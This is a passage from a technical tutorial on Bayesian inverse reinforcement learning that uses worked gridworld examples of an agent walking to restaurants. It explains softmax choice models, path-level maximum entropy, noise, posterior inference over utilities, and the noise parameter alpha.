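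Assuming perfect play later saves computation, which may explain some of its popularity. The action values don't depend on $\alpha$, so the observer can solve the MDP once for each candidate utility function and reuse the solution at any noise level. The observer has to rerun the other recursions for each value of $\alpha$.

### Choosing single moves or whole walks

In all these models Bob chooses one move at a time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply the softmax formula to entire paths. In a world without chance, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total utility:

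$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,U(\text{path})}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}} e^{\alpha\,U(\text{path})}}.$$

Ziebart and colleagues leave out $\alpha$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The donut lover's four walks have total utilities of 2.6, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 13.46, 12.18, 1.65 and 1.35, which add up to 28.64. He therefore goes to Donut South with probability 0.470, Donut North with 0.425, Noodle with 0.058 and Veg with 0.047.

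The 0.470 is the same figure that log-sum-exp gave for going left. With log-sum-exp values, the probability of a move is $\exp(\alpha(Q-V))$, where $Q$ is the utility of the step plus the $V$ of the next state. When these probabilities are multiplied along a walk, the $V$ of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The product is the exponential of $\alpha$ times the total utility, divided by a constant that depends only on the starting point. So if the outcome of every move is certain, a Bob who chooses corner by corner with log-sum-exp values is indistinguishable from one who picks a whole walk before leaving work.

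The other two recursions don't have this property. The Veg lover gets a total of 0.5 from either Noodle or Donut North. Under path-level softmax he goes to each with probability 0.109, but under perfect play later he goes to Noodle with probability 0.120 and Donut North with probability 0.103. He ends up at Noodle if he makes a mistake at the junction. He can make the equally bad mistake that leads to Donut North only if he gets the junction right and reaches the next corner, so he has fewer chances to make it.

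Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally good routes from A to B. One splits off at A, while the other two share their first stretch and divide later. Path-level softmax gives each route a probability of one third. A driver who chooses at each fork, considering only the best way onward, takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. On the way back from B to A, the forks come in a different order, so the probabilities change even though the routes are the same. Researchers call this label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. Ziebart and colleagues note that, as a result, the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

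The same effect is clearest when $\alpha$ is 0. Bob's preferences then don't affect his choices, but the two models still define random behaviour differently. If he tosses a coin at each corner, he reaches Donut South half the time, Noodle a quarter of the time, and each of the other two restaurants an eighth of the time. If he picks a walk at random, he reaches each restaurant a quarter of the time.

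To see which approach predicts better, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They represented the roads as an MDP with over 300,000 states and learned how drivers weighed features such as road type, speed and turns. They then tested the predictions on 7,403 held-out trips.

| Model | Share of route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of a trip |
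|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | not applicable |
| Softmax on single moves | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax on whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The path-level model matched the drivers' routes slightly better, and the difference in log probability means it gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability. Part of that gain could come from spreading the probability over fewer routes, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted the path-level model within a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

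Under path-level softmax, the agent is more likely to go to a place when more routes lead to it. If Bob has time for nine moves instead of eight, he can also reach Veg by the eastern street, which is two moves longer than the direct route. For the Veg lover at $\alpha = 1$, this raises the path-level probability of going up at the start from 0.88 to 0.92. If he instead assumes he will play perfectly later, the probability is 0.85 in both cases, because adding a second-best route doesn't improve the best one.

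In general, $n$ equally good routes to a place have the same effect on its path-level probability as an extra $(\log n)/\alpha$ of utility there. At $\alpha = 1$, a second route has the same effect as 0.69 of extra utility, nearly as much as Bob loses in seven moves. That might be reasonable for a taxi driver choosing among distinct roads, but it is hard to defend on an open grid. There are 20 shortest ways to cross a square by going three cells right and three cells up, and they differ only in the order of the steps. Together they have the same effect as adding 3.0 to the utility of whatever is on the far side, as much as Bob's favourite meal provides. Dividing the same square into smaller cells would increase the effect. The original map avoids this problem because Bob's streets are narrow and each restaurant has one route. For someone crossing a park, path-level softmax with a low $\alpha$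 is a questionable model.

### Noise in the agent and noise in the world

Outcomes can be uncertain as well as Bob's choices, and an agent who plans sensibly takes this into account. In one of the book's examples, Tom chooses between two restaurants whose meals vary in quality. The Italian restaurant serves a bad meal 20% of the time, a good one 60% and a spectacular one 20%. For the French restaurant, the figures are 5%, 90% and 5%. Tom values the three kinds of meal at −10, 6 and 8, so his average utility is 3.2 at the Italian restaurant and 5.3 at the French one. Softmax applies to these averages, and at $\alpha = 1$ he picks the French restaurant 89% of the time. He picks the Italian the other 11% of the time because of noise in his choice, since the averages already account for the variation in the meals.

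The hiking example shows how differently the two kinds of noise affect a plan. Alice's short route to the eastern peak takes five moves, four of them along the edge of the steep hill, and the safe route around the north takes nine. Each move reduces her utility by 0.1, so in dry weather she would lose an extra 0.4 on the safe route for no benefit, and she keeps to the edge.

On wet ground, where one step in ten goes sideways, she has about an 18% chance of falling on the short route if slips to either side are equally likely. A fall (−10) leaves her almost 20 worse off than reaching the peak (10), so the expected loss is roughly 3.5, far more than the 0.4 she saves by taking the short route. So she takes the longer route, and her first move is now up. The two routes would be about equally good with a 1% chance of slipping, so even slightly muddy ground would change her plan.

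Softmax noise has much less effect. Suppose the ground is dry and Alice chooses with $\alpha = 1$, expecting to act optimally after this step. Her first step to the right is worth 9.5. A step up is worth 9.3, because she can come straight back down, so she takes it nearly as often. A step down the hill is worth about −10, and she takes it roughly three times for every billion steps to the right. She therefore wastes steps but almost never falls, and she has little reason to avoid the edge. The book compares a softmax agent to a person who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but is careful when the stakes are high.

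This depends on softmax making mistakes rare when they would lose a lot of utility. Bajgar and colleagues mention another model, from Zheng and colleagues (2014), in which an agent behaves rationally apart from occasional deviations. If Alice were as likely to lapse at the edge as anywhere else, and knew it, she would have the same reason to keep away from it as she has on wet ground.

An observer who mistakes the source of the noise will misread Alice's behavior. Someone who didn't know about the mud would see her go the long way round and conclude that she was careless or preferred the northern route. Conversely, someone who sees her try to go right and slide down the hill should not infer that she wanted to slide. When the observer sees both the intended move and the outcome, the probability of the slide given that move is the same under every candidate utility function. Bajgar and colleagues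 show that such terms cancel from the posterior, so only her choices are evidence about what she wants.

Log-sum-exp and the path-level model also stop being equivalent when outcomes are random. To keep the calculation manageable in a random world, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential of a path's utility by the probability of its chance events. They justify this by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. The approximation did no harm in their model of Pittsburgh's roads, which was deterministic, but it would on Alice's hill.

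Suppose, to simplify, that the edge gives her a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −10, while the detour gives her 9 for certain. On average the edge is worth 8. Maximum causal entropy takes that average before exponentiating, so at $\alpha = 1$ Alice chooses the detour 73% of the time. The 2008 approximation averages the exponentials instead:

$$0.9\,e^{10} + 0.1\,e^{-10} \approx 19{,}800, \qquad e^{9} \approx 8{,}100.$$

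The fall contributes almost nothing to the first sum, so Alice takes the edge 71% of the time, as if she could count on not slipping. Making the fall worse would hardly change this, because its term is already close to zero. An observer using this approximation who saw a cautious hiker take the detour could not attribute her choice to a dislike of falling, and might conclude instead that she enjoys the northern route.

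## Computing the posterior from an observed path

Once the observer has choice probabilities for each candidate, the only other thing Bayes' rule needs is the moves Bob made. The posterior probability of a utility function $U$ is proportional to its prior times the softmax probability of every observed action:

$$P(U \mid \text{path}) \propto P(U)\prod_{t} C(a_t \mid s_t, U), \qquad C(a \mid s,U)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q_U(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q_U(s,b)}}.$$

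$a_t$ is the action Bob took in state $s_t$, the sum is over the actions available to him in that state, and $Q_U$ gives the action values he would have if $U$ were his utility function. The examples below use $\alpha = 1$ and action values that assume he acts optimally after the current action.

### Why the probabilities multiply

The probability of a sequence of events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The formula leaves out "given the first" because, under the softmax model, Bob's choice in a cell depends only on the cell and his utility function. Ramachandran and Amir get this independence by assuming that the agent's policy never changes. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) state the condition as a "stationary and Markovian" policy.

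The probabilities of where each move leads cancel out of the posterior, as they did for Alice's slide down the hill. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the probability of the starting point, assuming it is the same for every candidate. That assumption could be wrong for Bob. If he took his job because the office was near a noodle shop, his starting point is already evidence about his tastes.

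Bob's choices are independent only for a fixed utility function. If the observer doesn't know the function, each choice helps predict the next. If a friend had dropped Bob off at the junction, the observer would expect him to go up with probability 0.62, the average over the three candidates. After watching him walk there from work, the observer should lower this to 0.57, because the first move is evidence that he is the noodle lover. So the observer has to multiply the choice probabilities separately for each candidate before averaging over candidates.

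It is also important to keep the softmax denominators, because they differ between candidates. Ramachandran and Amir fold them into a single constant, which leaves a posterior proportional to $P(U)\,e^{\alpha \sum_t Q_U(s_t,a_t)}$. For a Bob who values every restaurant at 4, going left at the start is worth 3.6 and going up is worth 3.5, so he goes left with probability 0.525, exactly like the donut lover. Without the denominators, a single step to the left would make this Bob 2.7 times as probable as the donut lover, only because his Q-values are larger. Bajgar and colleagues keep the denominators in the likelihood.

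### Moves that carry no information

After going left at the start, Bob makes three more moves to reach Donut South. He can't turn back and there are no side streets, so each of these moves is his only option. Softmax gives a single option a probability of 1 whatever he likes to eat, so these moves don't change the posterior. Only one of the four moves to Donut South is therefore informative, compared with three of the seven moves to Veg.

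A free choice is just as uninformative if every candidate gives it the same probability. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a softmax agent picks among them at random, and watching it reveals nothing about the unknown rewards elsewhere. An earlier method, by Kweon and colleagues (2023), requests demonstrations from places where the agent's actions are hard to predict, so in this gridworld it keeps requesting them from the jail.

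### Three walks

Suppose Bob goes to Donut South. The observer multiplies each prior by the probability of going left at the start and rescales:

| Candidate | Prior | Left at the start | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.333 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.65 |
| Veg lover | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.051 | 0.19 |
| Noodle lover | 0.333 | 0.130 | 0.043 | 0.16 |

The observer still assigns a 35% probability to Bob preferring something other than doughnuts. At this noise level, a Bob with either of the other two preferences goes left by mistake about one time in seven, and nothing later in the walk can correct the impression this gives.

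If Bob goes to Veg, the observer can update after each of his three choices, using each posterior as the prior for the next update. Each cell in the table below gives the probability of the choice, then the posterior after rescaling.

| Candidate | Up at the start | Up at the junction | Up beside Donut North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.475 → 0.22 | 0.881 → 0.34 | 0.100 → 0.06 |
| Veg lover | 0.846 → 0.39 | 0.858 → 0.58 | 0.858 → 0.88 |
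| Noodle lover | 0.870 → 0.40 | 0.119 → 0.08 | 0.450 → 0.07 |

After the first move, Bob is slightly more likely to be a noodle lover than a Veg lover, even though he is heading for Veg. Noodle is two moves closer than Veg, so going left would have reduced a noodle lover's utility by 1.9 and a Veg lover's by only 1.7, which makes a noodle lover slightly less likely to go left. The Veg lover becomes more probable at the junction, because Bob doesn't turn right there and a noodle lover almost always would.

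The donut lover's probability falls, rises and falls again. It rises at the junction because both the donut lover and the Veg lover would probably have gone up there, so both gain probability that the noodle lover loses. Their predictions differ sharply only at the last choice, where the donut lover would have stopped at Donut North nine times out of ten.

The walk to Donut North begins with the same two moves, so the observer can start from 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08 and multiply by the probabilities of turning left into the shop:

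| Candidate | After two moves | Left into Donut North | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.335 | 0.900 | 0.302 | 0.70 |
| Veg lover | 0.582 | 0.142 | 0.082 | 0.19 |
| Noodle lover | 0.083 | 0.550 | 0.046 | 0.11 |

The observer ends up more confident that Bob loves doughnuts than after the visit to Donut South, even though he passed over the nearer branch. Passing it over does count against the donut lover, whose probability drops from 0.33 to 0.22 at the first move. But it costs him only one extra move, so a noisy donut lover does it almost half the time. Afterwards he turns down both noodles and salad in favour of doughnuts, which the Bob who went left never had the chance to do. (A Bob who set out for a salad and gave in to temptation would take the same walk, but none of the three candidates describes him.)

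A donut lover who wanted to make his tastes clear would therefore do better to take the longer walk. Ho and colleagues model such a person as choosing each path with probability proportional to a power of the posterior that the path would produce for his true reward function. The higher the power, the harder he tries to show his tastes. With a power of 1, he would go to Donut North 48% of the time and Donut South 44%, compared with 38% and 52% when he is only getting dinner.

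People do something similar. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 59 participants moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, participants who had to show the goal took the more revealing route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. The posteriors computed here assume that Bob doesn't choose his path to inform an observer.

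### Adding up the evidence

Multiplying many small numbers makes it hard to see which choice mattered. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two candidates turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(U_1 \mid \text{path})}{P(U_2 \mid \text{path})} = \log\frac{P(U_1)}{P(U_2)} + \sum_t \log\frac{C(a_t \mid s_t, U_1)}{C(a_t \mid s_t, U_2)}.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of $U_1$ against $U_2$. With natural logarithms, adding 0.69 doubles the odds and adding 2.3 multiplies them by ten. A forced move adds zero. The rescaling cancels, so the comparison doesn't depend on which other candidates are on the list.

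With equal priors, the log-odds start at zero. The table shows how much each choice adds to the log-odds in favour of the candidate utility function that ends up more probable.

| Walk | Comparison | At the start | At the junction | Beside Donut North | Total | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut South | Donut lover against Veg lover | 1.22 | – | – | 1.22 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Donut South | Donut lover against noodle lover | 1.39 | – | – | 1.39 | 4.0 to 1 |
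| Veg | Veg lover against donut lover | 0.58 | −0.03 | 2.15 | 2.70 | 14.9 to 1 |
| Veg | Veg lover against noodle lover | −0.03 | 1.97 | 0.65 | 2.59 | 13.3 to 1 |
| Donut North | Donut lover against Veg lover | −0.58 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.30 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Donut North | Donut lover against noodle lover | −0.61 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 1.89 | 6.6 to 1 |

(The last row appears to be off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

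On the walk to Donut South, all the evidence comes from the single choice at the start. On the other two walks, the most important choice depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Going up at the junction makes the noodle lover improbable on both walks, but it barely separates the donut lover from the Veg lover. The choice beside Donut North separates those two. The first move is weak evidence on both longer walks, and on the walk to Donut North it favors the wrong hypothesis.

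How much evidence a fork provides depends on which way Bob goes. At the start, going left shifts the log-odds by 1.22 towards the donut lover, while going up shifts them by only 0.58 towards the Veg lover. For any choice between two moves, these two amounts add up to $\alpha$ times the difference between the candidates' gaps in action value. Going left is better than going up by 0.1 for the donut lover and worse by 1.7 for the Veg lover, so the total is 1.8. The move that the observer expected less accounts for more of this total. With these two candidates and this $\alpha$, no single choice at the start can therefore shift the log-odds by more than 1.8.

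### When the observer sees only part of the walk

If the observer loses sight of Bob partway, they multiply only the probabilities of the choices they saw. They can ignore the rest of the path because the probabilities of all the ways Bob could have continued sum to 1 under each candidate. For example, if they see Bob go up at the start and then lose him, the posterior probabilities of the three candidates are 0.22, 0.39 and 0.40.

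A path with a missing beginning takes more care, because the posterior depends on how the agent reached the point where he was first seen. Suppose the observer first notices Bob beside Donut North and sees him turn left into the shop. If he walked there from work, he must have gone up twice, and the posterior for the donut lover is 0.70 as before. If a friend dropped him off at that spot, only the last choice counts. The posterior is then 0.57 for the donut lover and 0.35 for the noodle lover, up from 0.11, because there is no evidence that Bob turned down noodles.

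Sometimes the evidence is compatible with several complete walks. The observer then adds up their probabilities under each candidate before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{evidence} \mid U) = \sum_{\text{paths that fit}} P(\text{path} \mid U).$$

Suppose Bob comes back to the office with a donut box that doesn't name the branch. The donut lover had a probability of 0.525 of going to Donut South and 0.377 of going to Donut North, for a total of 0.902. The totals for the Veg lover and the noodle lover are 0.257 and 0.187. Rescaling the three totals to sum to 1 gives posterior probabilities of 0.67, 0.19 and 0.14, which lie between the posteriors for the two separate walks.

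The same sum handles a known destination with an unknown route. With nine moves instead of eight, Bob can reach Veg by the eastern street as well as directly. He now has a fourth choice, at the corner above Noodle, and turning right at the junction is no longer much of a mistake for the Veg lover. The observer has to recompute the choice probabilities before adding the routes:

| Candidate | Direct route to Veg | Eastern route to Veg | Sum | Posterior |
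|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.07 |
| Veg lover | 0.399 | 0.317 | 0.716 | 0.80 |
| Noodle lover | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.12 |

If the observer had seen Bob's route, the posterior probability of the Veg lover would have been 0.82 after the direct route and 0.79 after the eastern one. Knowing only where Bob ate is therefore nearly as informative here as seeing his route. The extra route also weakens the evidence from the direct route, which gave a posterior of 0.88 when Bob had only eight moves.

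On an open grid, the number of routes soon becomes too large to list. The observer can instead move probabilities forward one step at a time, adding up at each cell the probability that arrives from its neighbours. This requires a model that gives the probability of each move. In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2017) model the planning of partially observed people, cars and robots with randomised path-finding programs. These programs can produce sample paths, but there is no practical way to calculate the probability of a given path, so they propose Monte Carlo methods, which work from random samples.

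The posterior also depends on how the observer got the evidence. Suppose a cashier at Donut South mentions Bob only on evenings when he comes in. Given that the observer hears about an evening, "Donut South" has probability 1 under every candidate, so the location doesn't change the posterior. To learn anything from the cashier's reports, the observer also has to know how many evenings passed without a mention.

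### Several walks by the same agent

If Bob's tastes stay the same and each evening's noise is independent, the observer multiplies the likelihoods of the separate walks, or adds their log-odds, and the order of the evenings doesn't matter. The map can change between walks. For example, Evans and colleagues combine three episodes of one agent looking for food, and a road is closed in one of them. The observer then recomputes the action values for each map but keeps the same candidate utilities.

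Suppose Bob goes to Donut South on Monday and to Veg on Tuesday:

| Candidate | Donut South | Veg | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.525 | 0.042 | 0.0219 | 0.18 |
| Veg lover | 0.154 | 0.623 | 0.0962 | 0.77 |
| Noodle lover | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.0061 | 0.05 |

An evening at Veg is stronger evidence of the agent's preference than an evening at Donut South, so one of each doesn't cancel out. An agent that prefers Veg can end up at Donut South through one mistake at the start, and does so 15% of the time. An agent that prefers donuts has to walk past both donut shops to end up at Veg, which happens only 4% of the time. Counting visits would treat the two evenings as a tie.

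Multiplying likelihoods across paths is wrong if the paths come from people with different tastes. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) allows each path to have its own reward weights. Under its Dirichlet process prior, a new path has some probability of sharing an earlier path's weights and some probability of having new ones, so nobody has to choose the number of distinct sets of weights in advance.

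A small version of this works on Bob's map. Suppose the observer sees two walks from the same office, one to Donut South and one to Veg, but can't tell whether the same person took both. If the walks share one utility function, their joint probability is the average of the three products in the table, 0.041. If each walk has its own utility function drawn from the prior, the joint probability is 0.270 × 0.237, or 0.064. An observer who began with even odds should now put the probability of a shared utility function at 0.39. Two walks are too few to settle the question, but an observer who assumes there was one walker will conclude fairly confidently that the walker is a "Veg lover", when the walks may be those of two people who each went to the place they preferred.

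### The whole procedure

A program can check a short list of candidate utility functions one by one. Adding log probabilities is safer than multiplying probabilities, because the product over a long path can become too small for the computer to store.

```
given: candidates U[1..n] with prior probabilities p[1..n],
       observed walks, noise parameter alpha

for each candidate i:
    score[i] = log(p[i])
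    for each walk:
        Q = action values under U[i] on that walk's map,
            working backwards from the restaurants
        for each observed state s and action a:
            score[i] += alpha * Q(s,a)
                        - log(sum of exp(alpha * Q(s,b))
                              over all moves b allowed in s)

top = largest score
for each candidate i:
    weight[i] = exp(score[i] - top)
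for each candidate i:
    posterior[i] = weight[i] / sum of all weights
```

Subtracting the largest score before exponentiating doesn't affect the result, but it guarantees that at least one weight is 1. If several walks are on the same map, the program can compute $Q$ once per candidate and reuse it. If the observer saw only part of a walk, the program replaces the inner loop with the logarithm of the summed path probabilities.

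The inference programs in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* do the same thing in less code. They draw a utility table from the prior, build an agent with that table, and pass each recorded state and action to `observe`, which adds the action's log probability to the running score. The programming language then handles the enumeration and rescaling.

Ho and colleagues also enumerate the candidates, but calculate the probability of every path in advance, since their demonstrator has to compare paths before choosing one. On larger grids they limit the length of the paths and drop any that are too improbable under all the candidates. On Bob's map there are only four walks, so the complete set of posteriors fits in a small table:

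| Walk | Donut lover | Veg lover | Noodle lover | Probability of the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut South | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Donut North | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Noodle | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Veg | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The last column gives the probability the observer assigns to each walk before Bob sets out, averaged over the three candidates. These probabilities can be used to test the program, because weighting each posterior by the probability of its walk and adding the results must give back the prior. For the donut lover, 0.27 × 0.65 + 0.18 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.06 + 0.24 × 0.06 comes to one third, apart from rounding. If the test fails, there is a mistake in the likelihoods or the rescaling. Passing doesn't show that the action values are right, since any choice probabilities that sum to 1 will pass.

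## Choosing or inferring the noise parameter

The posteriors for Bob's walks all assumed a noise parameter of 1. Nothing Bob did supports that number, and other values lead to quite different conclusions. For the walk to Donut North, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Donut lover | Veg lover | Noodle lover | Probability of the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.171 |
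| 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.126 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the posterior equals the prior, because random moves give no information about the agent's utilities. As $\alpha$ rises, serious mistakes become less likely, so candidate utility functions lose probability if the walk would include a serious mistake under them. A Veg lover who turns left into Donut North gives up 1.8 of utility. He does this 14% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and about once in 8,000 times at $\alpha = 5$.

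The posterior in the last row is nearly certain even though the model fits badly. At $\alpha = 100$, even a donut lover would walk past the nearer branch only about once in 22,000 evenings.

Setting $\alpha$ too high makes the observer overconfident. An observer who assumes $\alpha = 5$ gives one candidate a probability above 0.999 after any of the four possible walks. But if Bob's real $\alpha$ is 1 and the three kinds of Bob are equally common, that candidate is right only 76% of the time. Setting $\alpha$ too low is a milder error. If the observer assumes 1 and Bob's real $\alpha$ is 5, the observer gives the leading candidate a probability between 0.65 and 0.88, although that candidate is right more than 99.9% of the time.

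### Treating α as another unknown

An observer who doesn't know $\alpha$ can give it a prior and infer it together with the utility function:

$$P(U,\alpha \mid \text{path}) \propto P(U)\,P(\alpha)\prod_t C(a_t \mid s_t, U, \alpha).$$

Adding up over the values of $\alpha$ then gives the posterior for each utility function. Suppose $\alpha$ is either 1 or 5, with equal probability, whatever Bob likes to eat. After the walk to Donut North, the joint table is:

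| Candidate | Likelihood, $\alpha=1$ | Likelihood, $\alpha=5$ | Posterior, $\alpha=1$ | Posterior, $\alpha=5$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Veg lover | 0.103 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| Noodle lover | 0.057 | 0.00003 | 0.06 | 0.00004 | 0.06 |
| All | | | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1 |

The donut lover's 0.82 is a little below the plain average of 0.70 and 0.9996 because the walk has also made $\alpha = 5$ less probable. This is entirely due to the other two candidates, who could only have ended up at Donut North by mistake, and mistakes are less likely at $\alpha = 5$. For the donut lover, the walk is almost equally likely at either value, because a more reliable donut lover is less likely to pass the nearer branch but makes fewer mistakes afterwards, and these effects nearly cancel.

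An observer can learn much more about $\alpha$ from inconsistent behaviour. If Bob goes to Donut South on Monday and to Veg on Tuesday, the two walks together are 600 times as probable at $\alpha = 1$ as at $\alpha = 5$. An observer who has fixed $\alpha$ at 5 can't conclude that it is lower. They are more than 99.9% sure on Monday that Bob loves doughnuts, and 98% sure on Tuesday that he loves salad. An observer who left $\alpha$ open would have gone from 80% to 77%. Consistent behaviour is weaker evidence, since two evenings at Veg favour $\alpha = 5$ by only about two and a half to one.

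In practice $\alpha$ usually has a continuous prior. The tutorial *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* infers it from a list of one diner's restaurant choices, with a uniform prior from 0 to 5 and the diner's utilities fixed in the program. If those utilities wrongly rank the French restaurant lower for a diner who always picks it, the best-fitting $\alpha$ is 0, and the mistake about his tastes looks like randomness in his choices.

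### What mistakes reveal

The softmax denominator is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels from the ratio of two actions' probabilities. Taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{C(a \mid s)}{C(b \mid s)} = \alpha\,\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\big).$$

So if the observer knows $\alpha$, they can read a difference in value off the frequencies of two actions. Suppose Bob has stood beside Donut North on 100 evenings and turned left on 90 of them. The log-odds are $\log(90/10) \approx 2.2$, so at $\alpha = 1$ turning left is worth about 2.2 more to him than carrying on to Veg. It also saves him two moves, so he must value doughnuts about 2.0 more than salad. (With 100 evenings, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.33.)

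If Bob never made mistakes, he would turn left on all 100 evenings, whether the difference was 2.2 or 0.02. As long as the map stays the same, his choices would show which option he prefers but not how much he prefers it.

The choices of a nearly perfect chooser also reveal little about the size of a large difference in utility. At $\alpha = 5$, the donut lover would carry on to Veg about once in 60,000 evenings, so the observer could infer only that he much prefers donuts. His choice at the start would be more useful, because he goes left there 62% of the time, which shows that the two donut walks are close in value.

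### Why α and the scale of utility cannot be separated

Because $\alpha$ only multiplies differences in value, the observer can learn the product but not the two factors. If every utility, including the time cost, doubles and $\alpha$ halves, every action value doubles and the choice probabilities stay the same, whichever way the observer computes what Bob expects of his later choices. A donut lover with utilities of 6, 2, 2 and −0.2 and $\alpha = 0.5$ takes each walk as often as one with 3, 1, 1 and −0.1 and $\alpha = 1$, so the observer could not distinguish them from any number of walks.

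Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same problem in games between two opponents, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like an irrational player with a lot at stake.

The joint table gave information about $\alpha$ only because all its candidate utility tables had the same fixed scale. If the list had also included each utility table multiplied by five, the enlarged tables at $\alpha = 1$ would have made the same predictions as the originals at $\alpha = 5$. Ratios of utilities are the same at every scale, so the donut lover would still walk up to twenty extra moves for donuts instead of salad.

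The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention. One can fix a single utility, such as the time cost, or fix the overall size of the feature weights. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, while Virk and colleagues make their squares add up to 1. The same donut lover then has quite different values of $\alpha$:

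| Convention | Doughnuts, Veg, Noodle, each move | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time cost of 0.1 | 3, 1, 1, −0.1 | 1 |
| Time cost of 1 | 30, 10, 10, −1 | 0.1 |
| Absolute values add up to 1 | 0.59, 0.20, 0.20, −0.02 | 5.1 |
| Squares add up to 1 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, −0.03 | 3.3 |

A value of $\alpha$ from another paper means little without the scale of the utilities. Many researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and let the utilities take whatever size fits, which is also a convention about scale. Economists need a further convention, which sets the level of the utilities but not their scale. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, they may fix the reward of one reference action in each state.

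A prior on $\alpha$ can also produce a definite answer, but the observer can't use the data to correct it, because combinations of $\alpha$ and utilities with the same product have the same relative probabilities in the posterior as in the prior. To learn $\alpha$ itself, the observer needs other evidence, such as choices from a task in which they already know the person's utilities.

### Where the softmax rule comes from

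*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) traces the softmax rule to Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option can be assigned a positive number $v$, and people choose it with probability $v$ divided by the sum of the $v$'s of all available options. The axiom doesn't specify how $v$ depends on utility, so softmax needs the additional assumption that $v$ is an exponential function of utility. With this assumption, adding the same amount to every option's utility doesn't change the choice probabilities.

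In McFadden's random utility model, which leads to the same formula, the standard deviation of Bob's moods is about $1.28/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, Bob's mood typically changes the value of an option by as much as 13 moves would, and at $\alpha = 5$ by as much as two or three moves would. Someone who knows Bob may be able to judge which value of $\alpha$ is more plausible.

The maximum-entropy argument applies when the observer knows only the average utility that Bob gets from a choice. Softmax has the highest entropy of all the sets of choice probabilities with that average, so using it means assuming as little as possible beyond the average. The average determines $\alpha$. For the donut lover beside Donut North, an average of 1.80 corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, 2.68 to $\alpha = 1$, and 2.90 to perfect choice.

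None of this shows that people make mistakes in the way softmax predicts. The maximum-entropy argument gives an observer a reason to use softmax when they have no better model. Luce's axiom does make a claim about people, but it fails in a simple case.

### Duplicate options

Under path-level softmax, a direction becomes more probable when more routes go that way, even if those routes are nearly identical. If two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on each side, adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25.

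Bobu and colleagues tested this prediction on a small grid with 80 people recruited online, three of whom they excluded for inattention. The first group chose between two equally short, symmetrical paths, with a third path through the obstacle as an attention check, and 47.5% went left. The second group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, softmax predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

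With only 37 people, the observed share is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, but the difference from softmax was statistically significant. An observer who trusted softmax and took $\alpha$ as 1 would also misread the group's preferences. They would conclude that people value the left path about 0.73 more than each path on the right, whereas the first group, if anything, slightly preferred the right.

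The alternative that Bobu and colleagues propose, called LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \frac{e^{U(\text{path})}}{\sum_{\text{other}} s(\text{path},\text{other})},$$

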